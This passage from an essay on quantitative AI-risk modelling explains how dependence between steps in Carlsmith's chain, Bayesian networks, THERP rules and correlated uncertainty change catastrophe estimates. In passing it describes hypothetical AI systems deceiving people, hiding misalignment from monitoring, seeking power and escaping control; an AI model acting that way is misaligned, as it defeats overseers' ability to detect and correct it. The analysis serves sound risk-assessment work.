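Weighting the last column by the chances gives 5.0%, almost the same as Carlsmith's total. The table's conditional probabilities for steps 3, 4 and 5 are 40%, 65% and 39%, also very close to his. Averaging each column with the original chances of each difficulty level, without updating them as steps occur, would give 40%, 49% and 24%, and a total of 2.3%. So if the table were accurate, dependence through alignment difficulty would account for more than half of Carlsmith's 5%, and he would already have included it.

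If new evidence shifted 20 percentage points from "easy" to "very hard", the total would rise from 5.0% to 8.4%. But many other tables would reproduce his figures equally well, so the split between rows has to come from separate judgements about how likely each step is at each level of difficulty.

People disagree about those judgements, even for the top row. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity could easily fail at a solvable problem, and gives an off-the-cuff 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is that easy. That is well below its author's overall figure, so difficulty still matters, but it is far above 0.15%. Anyone who agrees needs much larger numbers in the top row, and probably another factor for how careless developers are.

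There is similar disagreement about how likely each row is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned but still thinks Apollo-level difficulty is quite possible. Early in 2024 he had listed three ways a system might learn the wrong goals, with a probability that each would prove catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to misalignment from pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, 10–15% to reinforcement learning that accidentally selects for a misaligned personality, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks, which could reward seeking power. By November 2025 he had cut the first to 1–5%, because much larger models had still not shown the problem. He offered no new figures for the other two. The misaligned personalities seen so far had been easy to detect,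 and there had not yet been much training on long real-world tasks.

This argument is about what counts as evidence on θ. An observation changes the probability of a hard world only if it is more likely in one kind of world than in another. If models behave this well with probability 0.9 when alignment is easy and 0.8 when it is hard, seeing them do so lowers the probability of a hard world only from 50% to 47%. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed about what counts as evidence, arguing that the way today's systems turned out is already evidence on the difficult parts, since intelligence evidently need not look like ruthless optimization.

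Another post, *How hard a problem is alignment?*, guesses that the work is 10–20% done, and attributes much of the disagreement among experts to uncertainty about where the problem falls on Olah's scale. The gap between Carlsmith and Soares fits that explanation. For the three-step version of the argument, Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the gap comes from the last two steps, where alignment difficulty should matter most. But this compares only two people, who also disagree about many other things.

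The word "difficulty" also covers two questions. Martin notes that people disagree both about how hard it is to align an AI of a given capability and about how capable an aligned AI must be to reduce the danger from other systems. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, uses "High Impact Tasks" to help make this more precise. Two forecasters could agree completely about the technology and still choose different difficulty levels because one thinks a modest aligned system would be enough.

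### Take-off speed

Take-off speed is another common candidate for a shared factor. Carlsmith uses "take-off" for the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than that of 2021 to AI that is much more capable and much riskier. A fast take-off is one that takes little time. He distinguishes this from a discontinuous take-off, which breaks with past trends, and a concentrated one, which leaves a single group far ahead. A take-off could be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated.

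A fast take-off makes step 5 more likely. Carlsmith hopes for warning shots, in which weaker systems are caught trying to deceive people or gain resources. If the capable systems arrive soon afterwards, there is little time to learn from these incidents or pass laws. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability than in a slow take-off. Carlsmith says that a trillion dollars of damage need not grow into a complete loss of control, "especially in slower take-off scenarios".

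The effect on step 4 is less clear. Fewer warnings mean fewer chances to prevent serious damage, which raises the step's probability. But a slow take-off gives damage more time to add up, because flawed systems stay in use for longer and at more companies, some less cautious than others. Competition can also raise or lower the probability. A company that expects rivals to pull far ahead within months has a stronger incentive to deploy a system before it is ready, while a company that is pulling ahead may gain more by keeping its best system in-house.

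Suppose the second set of considerations wins, and that fast and slow take-offs are equally likely. With invented numbers, let step 4 have a probability of 0.5 in a fast take-off and 0.8 in a slow one, and let step 5 have a probability of 0.7 in a fast take-off and 0.2 in a slow one. Averaging over the two speeds gives 0.65 and 0.45, whose product is 0.29. The correct probability that both happen is

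(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.255

Here the shared factor lowers the total, because a trillion dollars of damage is evidence of a slow take-off, which reduces the probability of step 5 from 0.45 to 0.39. If the warnings mattered more, so that a fast take-off raised the probability of both steps, the same factor would raise the total.

### Choosing a factor

A chain can have several shared factors, and their effects on the dependence between steps can cancel out. Suppose two steps each have probability 0.5. Hard alignment adds 0.2 to both, and easy alignment subtracts 0.2 from both. A fast take-off adds 0.2 to the second step and subtracts 0.2 from the first, and a slow one does the reverse. If all four combinations are equally likely, the probability that both steps happen is 0.45 when alignment is hard and 0.05 when it is easy, whatever the speed of take-off. The average is 0.25, which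 equals the product of the marginals.

These two steps are independent overall, so multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives the correct total of 0.25. Learning that alignment is hard would still raise the total to 0.45. A modeller who included alignment difficulty but left out take-off would get 0.29, so accounting for only one shared factor can make the estimate less accurate than ignoring both.

A factor that affects only one step can't make the steps dependent. For example, progress in chips might affect only step 1, making it 90% likely if progress is fast and 40% likely if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, step 1 has a 65% chance. Using 65% directly would give the same total, so the forecaster could leave chips out unless they expected news about chips and needed to update the total in response.

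Shared factors are easy to miss. The date at which powerful AI arrives affects step 3 as well as whether step 1 happens by 2070. Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and an early arrival would leave less time, so it would raise the probability of both steps. Soares wrote that most of his hope of survival came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect".

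Factors can also be too broad. For example, "humanity handles AI badly" might turn out to mean that all six steps happen. Given this factor, the steps are trivially independent, since each has either a probability of 1 or a probability that no longer affects the total. The total is then just the probability that humanity handles AI badly, so the forecaster has guessed the answer under another name. Any set of steps has a factor like this, because θ can always be defined as the complete list of which steps happen. A shared-factor model's fit is therefore not evidence for the model unless something restricts what θ can be.

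Few people would propose a factor that empty, but milder versions are common. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* objects to take-off speed for this reason. One well-known definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls a take-off slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Larsen finds the cut-off arbitrary and thinks that people easily add other assumptions to the word "slow", such as that the public has become aware of the danger or that alignment is easier. Defining the factor that way assumes much of the dependence between the steps. Larsen would rather discuss when particular milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research, will arrive and how far apart they will be. One reply defended the distinction between smooth and abrupt progress, saying that it had been a main source of disagreement about AI safety for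 about ten years and that asking for dates would turn a debate about models of the world into shallow forecasting.

An observer could check Larsen's milestones without knowing the eventual outcome, which is one clear advantage in a probability chain. Alignment difficulty is harder to check this way. The lower levels of Martin's scale each name a technique that a laboratory can try, but from level 8 the scale assumes a "sharp left turn", in which systems suddenly become able to evade any attempt to align them. The top of the scale therefore combines an assumption about how abruptly capabilities arrive with one about how hard the technical problem is. A forecaster who used the scale alongside a separate factor for abrupt progress would have to make the two factors depend on each other, or else give some probability to a level 8 world with no abrupt change.

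## Conditional probability tables and Bayesian networks

A model with one shared factor is awkward when two factors depend on each other or one step directly affects the next. A Bayesian network can represent both cases. It is a diagram of variables, with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, called its parents. Each variable also has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The one-factor model is a Bayesian network in which a single parent has an arrow to every step and there are no other arrows.

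The arrows may not form a loop. The joint probability of all the variables is then a product with one entry from each table:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its parents) × P(X₂ | its parents) × … × P(Xₙ | its parents)

When variables are listed with causes before effects, the chain rule conditions each variable on all the earlier ones. A Bayesian network conditions it only on its parents, which assumes that the other earlier variables add no information once the parents are known. The network's independence assumptions therefore come from its missing arrows. An arrow allows dependence but doesn't require it, since the rows of a conditional probability table can all be equal. A network with an arrow from every variable to every later one assumes no independence and is equivalent to the chain rule.

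*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning arguments about AI risk into formal models, recommends Carlsmith's argument for this treatment because his probabilities translate directly into network parameters. They supply only some of those parameters, however. If each of the six steps can depend on all the earlier ones, the tables need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities, and Carlsmith gives the six for cases where every earlier step has happened. Those six are enough to calculate the probability that all six steps happen. The other 57 matter for estimating how likely a catastrophe is if step 2 fails, or how observing step 4 would change the probability of step 2.

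### A network with two parents

Suppose the three steps are that developers deploy a misaligned system, that their monitoring misses the warning signs, and that the emergency response comes too late. Alignment difficulty affects the first two, because a system that is hard to align may also be good at hiding its misalignment. Take-off speed affects the last two, because a fast take-off leaves people less time to notice and react. In this example, the numbers are invented, and alignment is hard with probability 0.5 and, independently, take-off is fast with probability 0.4.

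| Alignment | Take-off | Probability | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | fast | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| hard | slow | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| easy | fast | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.070 |
| easy | slow | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives a total of 0.145. The marginal probabilities of the steps are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.40, and their product is 0.098.

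The network needs ten numbers: one for each parent, two each for steps 1 and 3, and four for step 2. An unrestricted joint distribution over five yes-or-no variables needs 31.

Now suppose the forecaster learns only that monitoring missed the warning signs (step 2). The first row and step 2 occur together with probability 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. The corresponding figures for the other rows are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.03, so the total probability of step 2 is 0.49. The first two rows, where alignment is hard, contribute 0.36 of that total, so the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.36 / 0.49 = 0.73. By the same method, the probability of a fast take-off rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The probability of step 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and that of step 3 from 0.40 to 0.49.

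If the forecaster then learns that step 1 happened too, the probability of hard alignment rises to 0.92, but that of a fast take-off falls back to 0.52. Hard alignment is now a good enough explanation for the monitoring failure, so there is less reason to suspect a fast take-off. Statisticians call this "explaining away". It lowers the probability of step 3 from 0.49 to 0.46, even though no arrow in the network has a negative effect. If the forecaster had not known about step 2, learning that step 1 happened would not have changed the probability of step 3, because steps 1 and 3 have no parent in common.

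The chain's conditional probabilities are 0.50, 0.628 and 0.461, which also multiply to 0.145. But the network can be reused when beliefs change. If new evidence raises the probability of a fast take-off to 0.6, the forecaster changes that one number and gets an overall probability of 0.19.

The parents can also depend on each other. A fast take-off leaves less time for alignment research, so one could draw an arrow from take-off to alignment and make hard alignment 65% likely if take-off is fast and 40% likely if it is slow. This requires one extra number. The marginal probability of hard alignment is still 50%, but the total rises to 0.165.

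### Tables that grow too fast

Filling in the tables takes the most work. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k probabilities, which is 8 for three parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Parents with more values make the table even larger. Replacing "hard or easy" with the ten levels of Martin's difficulty scale would give step 2 twenty rows instead of four, and hardly anybody could estimate the chance of a monitoring failure separately for each row.

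Noisy-OR is a formula that fills in the whole table from about k numbers. It suits effects that any one of several causes could produce. Each cause i, when present, produces the effect with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. A "leak" probability covers causes that are not in the network. The effect fails to happen only if the leak and every cause that is present all fail to produce it:

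P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − pᵢ) for each cause present, all multiplied together

For step 2, the leak is 0.1, the probability when alignment is easy and take-off is slow. To match the table's 0.6 for hard alignment alone and 0.5 for fast take-off alone, the two p's must be 0.56 and 0.44. The formula then gives 0.78 when both are present, but the table has 0.9. Replacing 0.9 with 0.78 lowers the total from 0.145 to 0.131.

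The difference comes from noisy-OR's main assumption, that causes don't reinforce each other. A deceptive system and a rushed monitoring team might together make failure much more likely than their separate effects would imply. Noisy-OR also can't represent a cause that sometimes prevents the effect, such as an early accident that frightens people into being careful.

Noisy-AND is for effects that need several conditions at once. If all the conditions hold, the effect happens with probability c. Each missing condition multiplies this by sᵢ, the chance that its absence doesn't prevent the effect, which is zero if the condition is indispensable. Both formulas need k + 1 numbers for k parents, so a variable with ten parents needs 11 instead of 1,024. Noisy-AND also assumes that whether one missing condition prevents the effect is independent of whether another does, so it can't represent a case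 where lacking two conditions lowers the probability more than multiplying by both factors would.

### The five levels in THERP

Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear control rooms, use a coarser rule from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann described it for the US nuclear regulator in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst estimates N, the chance that a person fails at a second task if it doesn't depend on the first, and then picks one of five levels of dependence to get the chance of the second failure given the first.

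| Dependence | Chance of a second failure | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | N | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| high | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.5005 |
| complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and 1, with a weight on the 1 of 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. If both tasks have the same chance of failure, this weight equals the correlation between the failures. The last column shows that even low dependence turns a one-in-1,000 mistake into a one-in-20 mistake.

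In a draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the example of a technician who forgets to reconnect a back-up generator one time in 100, and an inspector who misses the error one time in ten. The generator is therefore left disconnected one time in 1,000. If the inspector's rate was estimated assuming no dependence between the two errors, but the true level of dependence were high, the generator would be left disconnected one time in 180.

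The draft separates direct dependence between tasks from common causes such as stress. In a network, direct dependence would be an arrow between the steps and a common cause would be a shared parent. Swain and Guttmann thought the distinction was not very useful for human performance, because nearly all of the dependence acts through the person's state of mind, and they did not try to separate the two in practice. They also noted that somebody who has just made a mistake may take extra care, but none of the five formulas can give a failure probability below N.

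*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated the weight from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" weight. But each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Because every pair had at least one such trial, the examples couldn't have included a pair with no sign of dependence, so they can't establish that the usual weights are too low.

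For a probability chain, the rule has the advantage of needing very little input. In the earlier two-state example, the probability of the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.68 given the first, which corresponds to a weight of 36%, between moderate and high dependence. But THERP conditions each task only on the one before it, so evidence about a shared factor doesn't accumulate. It would give 0.68 again for the third step instead of the correct 0.765, and the probability of all three steps would be 0.23 instead of 0.26.

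### A network for misaligned AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. One exception is *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, which TD_Pilditch posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022. TD_Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inferences and says they are not an expert on AI, built a network of 11 yes-or-no variables around artificial general intelligence (AGI). Five of the variables have no parents.

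| Variable without parents | Probability by 2070 | What it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is available and affordable | 65% | whether anyone builds an AGI |
| A workable design exists | 65% | misaligned goals, escape from control, power, building |
| Users can't see what the AGI could do | 50% | incentive to build and deploy |
| Its surroundings offer the means to cause a catastrophe | 20% | power |
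| Users don't understand those surroundings | 40% | misaligned goals, escape from control |

Given a workable design, the probability of misaligned goals is 80% if users don't understand the AGI's surroundings and 60% if they do. The figures for escape from control are the same. Given the hardware and design, the probability that somebody builds the AGI is 95% if there is an incentive and 50% if there isn't. A catastrophe requires misaligned goals, escape, power and a finished AGI. If all four are present, its probability is 95% with an incentive to deploy and 10% without.

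The table for building has eight rows but is a noisy-AND, with c = 0.95 and a factor of 0.53 for a missing incentive. The table for incentive, which has four parents and 16 rows, is not a noisy-AND. When users can see what the AGI is like and it lacks the power to cause a catastrophe, the probability of an incentive is 80% if it has neither misaligned goals nor the ability to escape, 70% if it has one of them, and 1% if it has both. A noisy-AND would give 61% for the last case. People might well tolerate either defect alone but not both together, and only a full table can represent that.

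The author ran the network 10,000 times for each year, varying the inputs, and got a 1.68% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. Assuming that somebody has built an AGI raises these to 5.32% and 11.22%. The 2070 result is easy to check by hand. The central inputs give

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 1.6%

The 0.472 is the probability of both misaligned goals and escape, given a design. The 0.395 comes from combining the last two tables and averaging over whether there is an incentive.

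Multiplying the marginal probabilities of the four requirements by the average chance of catastrophe would give only 0.5%. This is too low mainly because all four requirements need a workable design, so the product counts its 65% probability four times. Correcting for that alone gives about 1.8%. The other links partly cancel out, and their net effect lowers the total to 1.6%.

This doesn't mean a network would triple Carlsmith's 5%, since his figures were already conditional. The network's total is lower than his mostly because of its inputs. Carlsmith's single 65% is the probability that building such systems is possible and affordable. The network gives hardware and design 65% each, with no arrow between them, so the probability of having both is only 42%. If hardware and design always came together, the network's total would be 2.4%.

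The network also omits other dependences. Alignment difficulty is not a variable, and given a workable design, the correlation between misaligned goals and escape from control is only 0.04. If the two went together completely, the total would be 2.3%. The author mentions that warning shots might help users understand both the AGI and its surroundings better, but those two variables have no common parent. The author also acknowledges that, in the network, an event in one year does not affect the next year.

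In a later, slightly amended version of the piece, TD_Pilditch wrote that several inputs had probably risen since the release of newer GPT models, particularly the feasibility of building an AGI. Setting the probabilities for hardware and design to 100%, and changing nothing else, would raise the 2070 figure from 1.6% to 3.7%.

### A network for cyber risk

AI developers have published thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. For cyberattacks, these often depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significantly". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such thresholds into probabilities.

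Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its causes include the language ability of the attackers' AI model and the defenders' email filtering. Another variable, the increase in phishing volume, has four possible values and might depend on how easily attackers can get AI tools and how well defenders detect attacks. The inputs would come from model evaluations, attack records and expert judgement. Each expert's opinion would be treated as a hypothetical data set, which is larger the more confident the expert is.

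The report gives no overall probability of phishing success or of crossing a threshold. Jackson and colleagues say there is no standard method yet for turning evaluation results into probabilities, which is a large gap because the plan relies on those results. One study they cite found that 54% of recipients clicked on automated phishing emails, against 12% for ordinary ones. That is useful evidence for one row of a table, but it is little help with the rows where the filter is better or the staff have had training.

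The network represents the dependence between attack and defence, which a list of capability scores leaves out. The same study found that a Claude model could spot 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Progress in AI is therefore a common parent of attack and defence, and it pushes the outcome in opposite directions through the two. But a single network without loops can't represent attackers adapting to a new filter and defenders adapting in turn. That requires a copy of the variables for each period, arrows from one period to the next, and many more numbers. The illustration also covers only one employee. Whether a whole company is safe depends on how strongly its employees' mistakes are correlated, and all the employees rely on the same filter.

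### Whether the arrows are just guesses

One can object that people made up the arrows in both networks, since there is no data set of AI catastrophes to learn them from. Jackson and colleagues concede that experts often disagree and that the field has no objective data for validating a network about intolerable risks. Even plentiful data might not settle an arrow's direction. For example, the commuter's record of rain and late trains fits an arrow from rain to delays and an arrow from delays to rain equally well.

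Someone who multiplies marginal probabilities is in effect using a network with no arrows, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a network forces people to say what would have to be true for the event to happen, even when the network predicts poorly.

A network also shows how much each disagreement changes the total. In the worked example with two parents, the total is 14.5%. If a critic denies that take-off speed affects the emergency response but accepts everything else, including the marginal probability of 0.40, the total falls to 12.6%. If the critic instead denies that alignment difficulty affects monitoring, it falls to 11.9%. The two sides can then decide whether a difference of two or three percentage points matters to them.

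This defence works better for arrows than for missing variables. The forum network's diagram omits alignment difficulty, and readers would notice only if they already had that variable in mind. The defence also depends on readers examining the network. The forum post colour-coded every table entry by how much support it had and marked the weakest as placeholders for experts to improve, but it drew no comments.

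## Uncertain estimates that rise and fall together

Forecasters are often unsure of the probabilities they estimate for a chain or network. A common way to allow for this is to give each probability a range, then run a simulation that draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, thousands of times over. The forecaster has to decide whether a high draw for one step should make a high draw for another more likely.

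Write x for the uncertain probability of one step, and y for the uncertain probability of the next step given the first. The total is xy, and its average is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the average over the forecaster's uncertainty about the estimates. If y tends to be above its average when x is above its own, the estimates are dependent and their covariance is positive. If x and y vary independently, the covariance is zero and the average total is the product of the average estimates, however wide the ranges are.

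An estimate for the second step that is properly conditioned on the first step happening already includes the covariance. The extra term is therefore needed only when the range for y describes what the forecaster believes now, before learning whether the first step happens.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the forecaster thinks both values are equally likely. If the estimates vary independently, their product is 0.04 a quarter of the time, 0.16 half of the time and 0.64 a quarter of the time. The mean is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, but the median is 0.16.

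The median falls because high and low draws don't cancel out in a product. Replacing 0.5 with 0.2 divides the product by 2.5, while replacing 0.5 with 0.8 multiplies it by only 1.6, so one of each lowers the product. The less common cases in which every draw is high keep the mean up.

If the two estimates always move together, as they do in the two-state example, the covariance of 0.09 raises the mean to 0.34. Both effects grow with the length of the chain:

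| Steps | Total with every step at 0.5 | Median, independent draws | Mean, independent draws | Mean, one draw for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 25% | 34% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 13% |

When uncertain estimates are independent, the median of their product isn't always below the mean. If each of two estimates has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 0, their product is 1 in 81% of cases, so its median is 1 and its mean is 0.81.

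### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear risk analysts met this problem with identical components. Suppose a safety system fails only if two valves of the same make both fail, and the analyst estimates their failure probability from one set of records. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other, even if the valves have no physical connection, because both use the same number. A simulation should therefore draw one value and use it for both valves. In 1981, George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the mistake of drawing a separate value for each. Analysts call the link the state-of-knowledge correlation because it comes from what the analyst knows, not from the valves.

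Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 1 in 10,000 and the 95th percentile is ten times that. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

For a lognormal distribution, the mean of the square is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean, and here that factor is 7.1. Drawing a separate rate for each valve gives an average probability of about 1 in 14 million that both fail, while drawing one rate for both gives about 1 in 2 million.

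The factor depends heavily on how uncertain the failure rate is. If the 95th percentile is only three times the median, the factor falls to about 1.6. With three valves and the original uncertainty, it rises to about 360, but nearly all of that comes from the small chance that the failure rate is hundreds of times its median. An analyst who finds such high rates implausible shouldn't rely on the 360.

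Common-cause failures are a separate problem that would remain even if everyone knew each valve's failure rate exactly. An analyst who is unsure of the rate has to allow for both effects.

No two steps in a chain about AI have exactly the same probability, so their estimates should be less closely linked than those for two valves. But forecasters are usually much more uncertain than engineers, and their chains are longer.

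### The 1.6% estimate

The best-known attempt to simulate Carlsmith's chain is *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which a health economist writing as Froolow entered in a 2022 essay contest. The contest's sponsor, a charitable foundation called the Future Fund, had estimated about a 15% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if somebody builds AGI. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Froolow took the invention of AGI as given and added a step for whether people would refrain from deliberately using AGI to cause a catastrophe. The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

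Froolow simulated 5,000 chains, each time picking one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplying the six answers. A single chain might combine one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about containment. Just over half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of these 5,000 results, converted back to a probability. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%.

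Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers at each step gives 9.74%, which is almost identical. So the simulation itself did not change the mean, as the covariance formula predicts for independent draws. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow had also averaged the answers at each step by their odds, and answers such as 99.9% raise that kind of average a lot.

### Which average is a probability

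Several commenters objected that a probability to bet on has to be the arithmetic mean, and one gave an example much like this. A player is equally likely to face a game with a 1% chance of winning or one with a 49% chance. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. In 200 such games, the player should expect 1 win from the 100 hard games and 49 from the 100 easier ones. The 50 wins bring in $4,000 and the 150 losses cost $3,000, so the game is worth playing. A player who used the arithmetic mean of the two chances, 25%, would rightly play, but one who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 9% chance, would turn down a profitable bet.

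Froolow's own results lead to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

There is some evidence that the geometric mean of odds works well for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, and Froolow leaned mildly towards it for that reason. But most of the 5,000 simulated chains are combinations of answers that no single respondent gave, so it is doubtful that this evidence applies to them.

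Froolow borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has detected alien civilisations. The low results answer that question because it depends on how often the simulated number of civilisations is zero. If a coin flip decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. In the AI case, each simulated result is already a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is the average of those results.

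Froolow answered that the choice of average was a side issue. The essay's main claim was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that a low-risk world and a high-risk world need different policies. This would matter a lot if true, but the survey can't establish it. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome is a coin flip, and another because they think alignment is either nearly hopeless or nearly trivial and nobody knows which. The survey records the same number for both, so the spread of its answers shows how much people disagree, not how much the risk differs between possible worlds.

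### Froolow's defence of independence

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". A commenter illustrated the problem with two forecasters and a six-step chain, where one forecaster gives every step 10% and the other gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either forecaster, the mean is 2.6%, and a typical chain, with three answers from each, comes to 0.1%, which is far from either forecaster's total.

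Froolow replied that the survey answers were only modestly correlated. The correlation was greater than chance would produce, but it mostly involved the alignment step, and Froolow knew of no strong theoretical argument that any particular pair of steps should be closely linked. The essay had also tried a shorter chain that merged some steps, so that answers to the merged questions stayed together. This made very low results less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

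The test with the shorter chain can't show that correlation is harmless, because it uses an average that correlation barely affects. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. Dependence therefore doesn't change the geometric mean of probabilities, and it hardly changes the geometric mean of odds when the probabilities are small. In the example of the two forecasters, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.1% whether or not their answers stay together.

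Another commenter suggested a better test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the simulation. Froolow did so:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The right-hand column compares the product of the averages (9.65%) with the average of the products (17.3%), so the gap is an estimate of how much covariance adds. Some of the gap may be due to respondents who skipped questions. Froolow judged that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, but did not consider this a fatal flaw when the uncertainty already spanned a factor of ten.

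Modest correlations can plausibly produce a gap that large because six steps form 15 pairs. If two estimates have a correlation of 0.2 and each has a standard deviation equal to half its mean, their covariance raises the average of their product by 5%. Fifteen such pairs raise the average of the six-step product by roughly 75%.

The survey also asked respondents directly for the chance of catastrophe, and their answers averaged 23.2%, using the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying each person's own steps and averaging the results the same way gives 2.3%, a tenth as much. A few respondents with very small products could account for much of this gap, because the geometric mean is very sensitive to them. The gap would also be expected if people's estimates for the steps were too low to reflect what they believed about the outcome. The essay instead compared the 23.2% with the 18.7%, which was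 averaged differently, by multiplying group averages for the steps, and took their closeness as a sign that people's answers were consistent.

Whether to keep a respondent's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If some people are pessimistic about every step because they think alignment is hard, the correlation reflects a real possibility about the world, and mixing answers from different respondents loses that information. If they are pessimistic by temperament, treating each answer separately is easier to justify. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct. But for anyone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right about the whole chain, the right estimate is the average of the respondents' totals, 17.3%.

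### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion from a similar model. The paper came from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, and its model runs in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. Users can enter their own figures for Carlsmith's steps or choose those of his report's reviewers. The model then puts a distribution around each figure, as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. The distributions are logit-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the odds is normally distributed, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

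With Carlsmith's original estimates as the starting point, the median total falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the distributions widen. The mean total falls only very slightly, because the model fixes each input's median, and widening a distribution around a fixed median slightly changes its mean. Fixing the input means instead removes this small drop.

The article calls the apparent drop in risk an illusion, and supports this by splitting survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Some people think catastrophe is the default and survival requires several things to go right. Suppose survival takes two successes, each with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. The median chance of survival is then 16%, so the median risk is 84%, compared with a mean of 75%. Extra uncertainty now seems to increase the risk. An analyst who reports the median can therefore make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming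 by choosing which outcome to split into steps.

According to the article, the model's curve also shows a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. Because the model draws the six answers independently, the curve describes imaginary experts who might be very worried about alignment but quite relaxed about everything that follows from it. Real reviewers' answers were positively correlated, which indicates that they tended to be more consistent.

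The article gives the covariance formula and acknowledges that the covariances between the estimates are probably not zero, but its model does not represent them. Its conclusion that uncertainty makes the world look neither safer nor more dangerous therefore holds only if the estimates are independent. In the two-step example, shared uncertainty raised the mean from 0.25 to 0.34. A forecaster who replaces fixed marginal estimates with ranges that move together should end up more worried.

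### Drawing from one expert at a time

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, uses a simple method that keeps some of this dependence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is itself a chain, since an attack has to get through every step.

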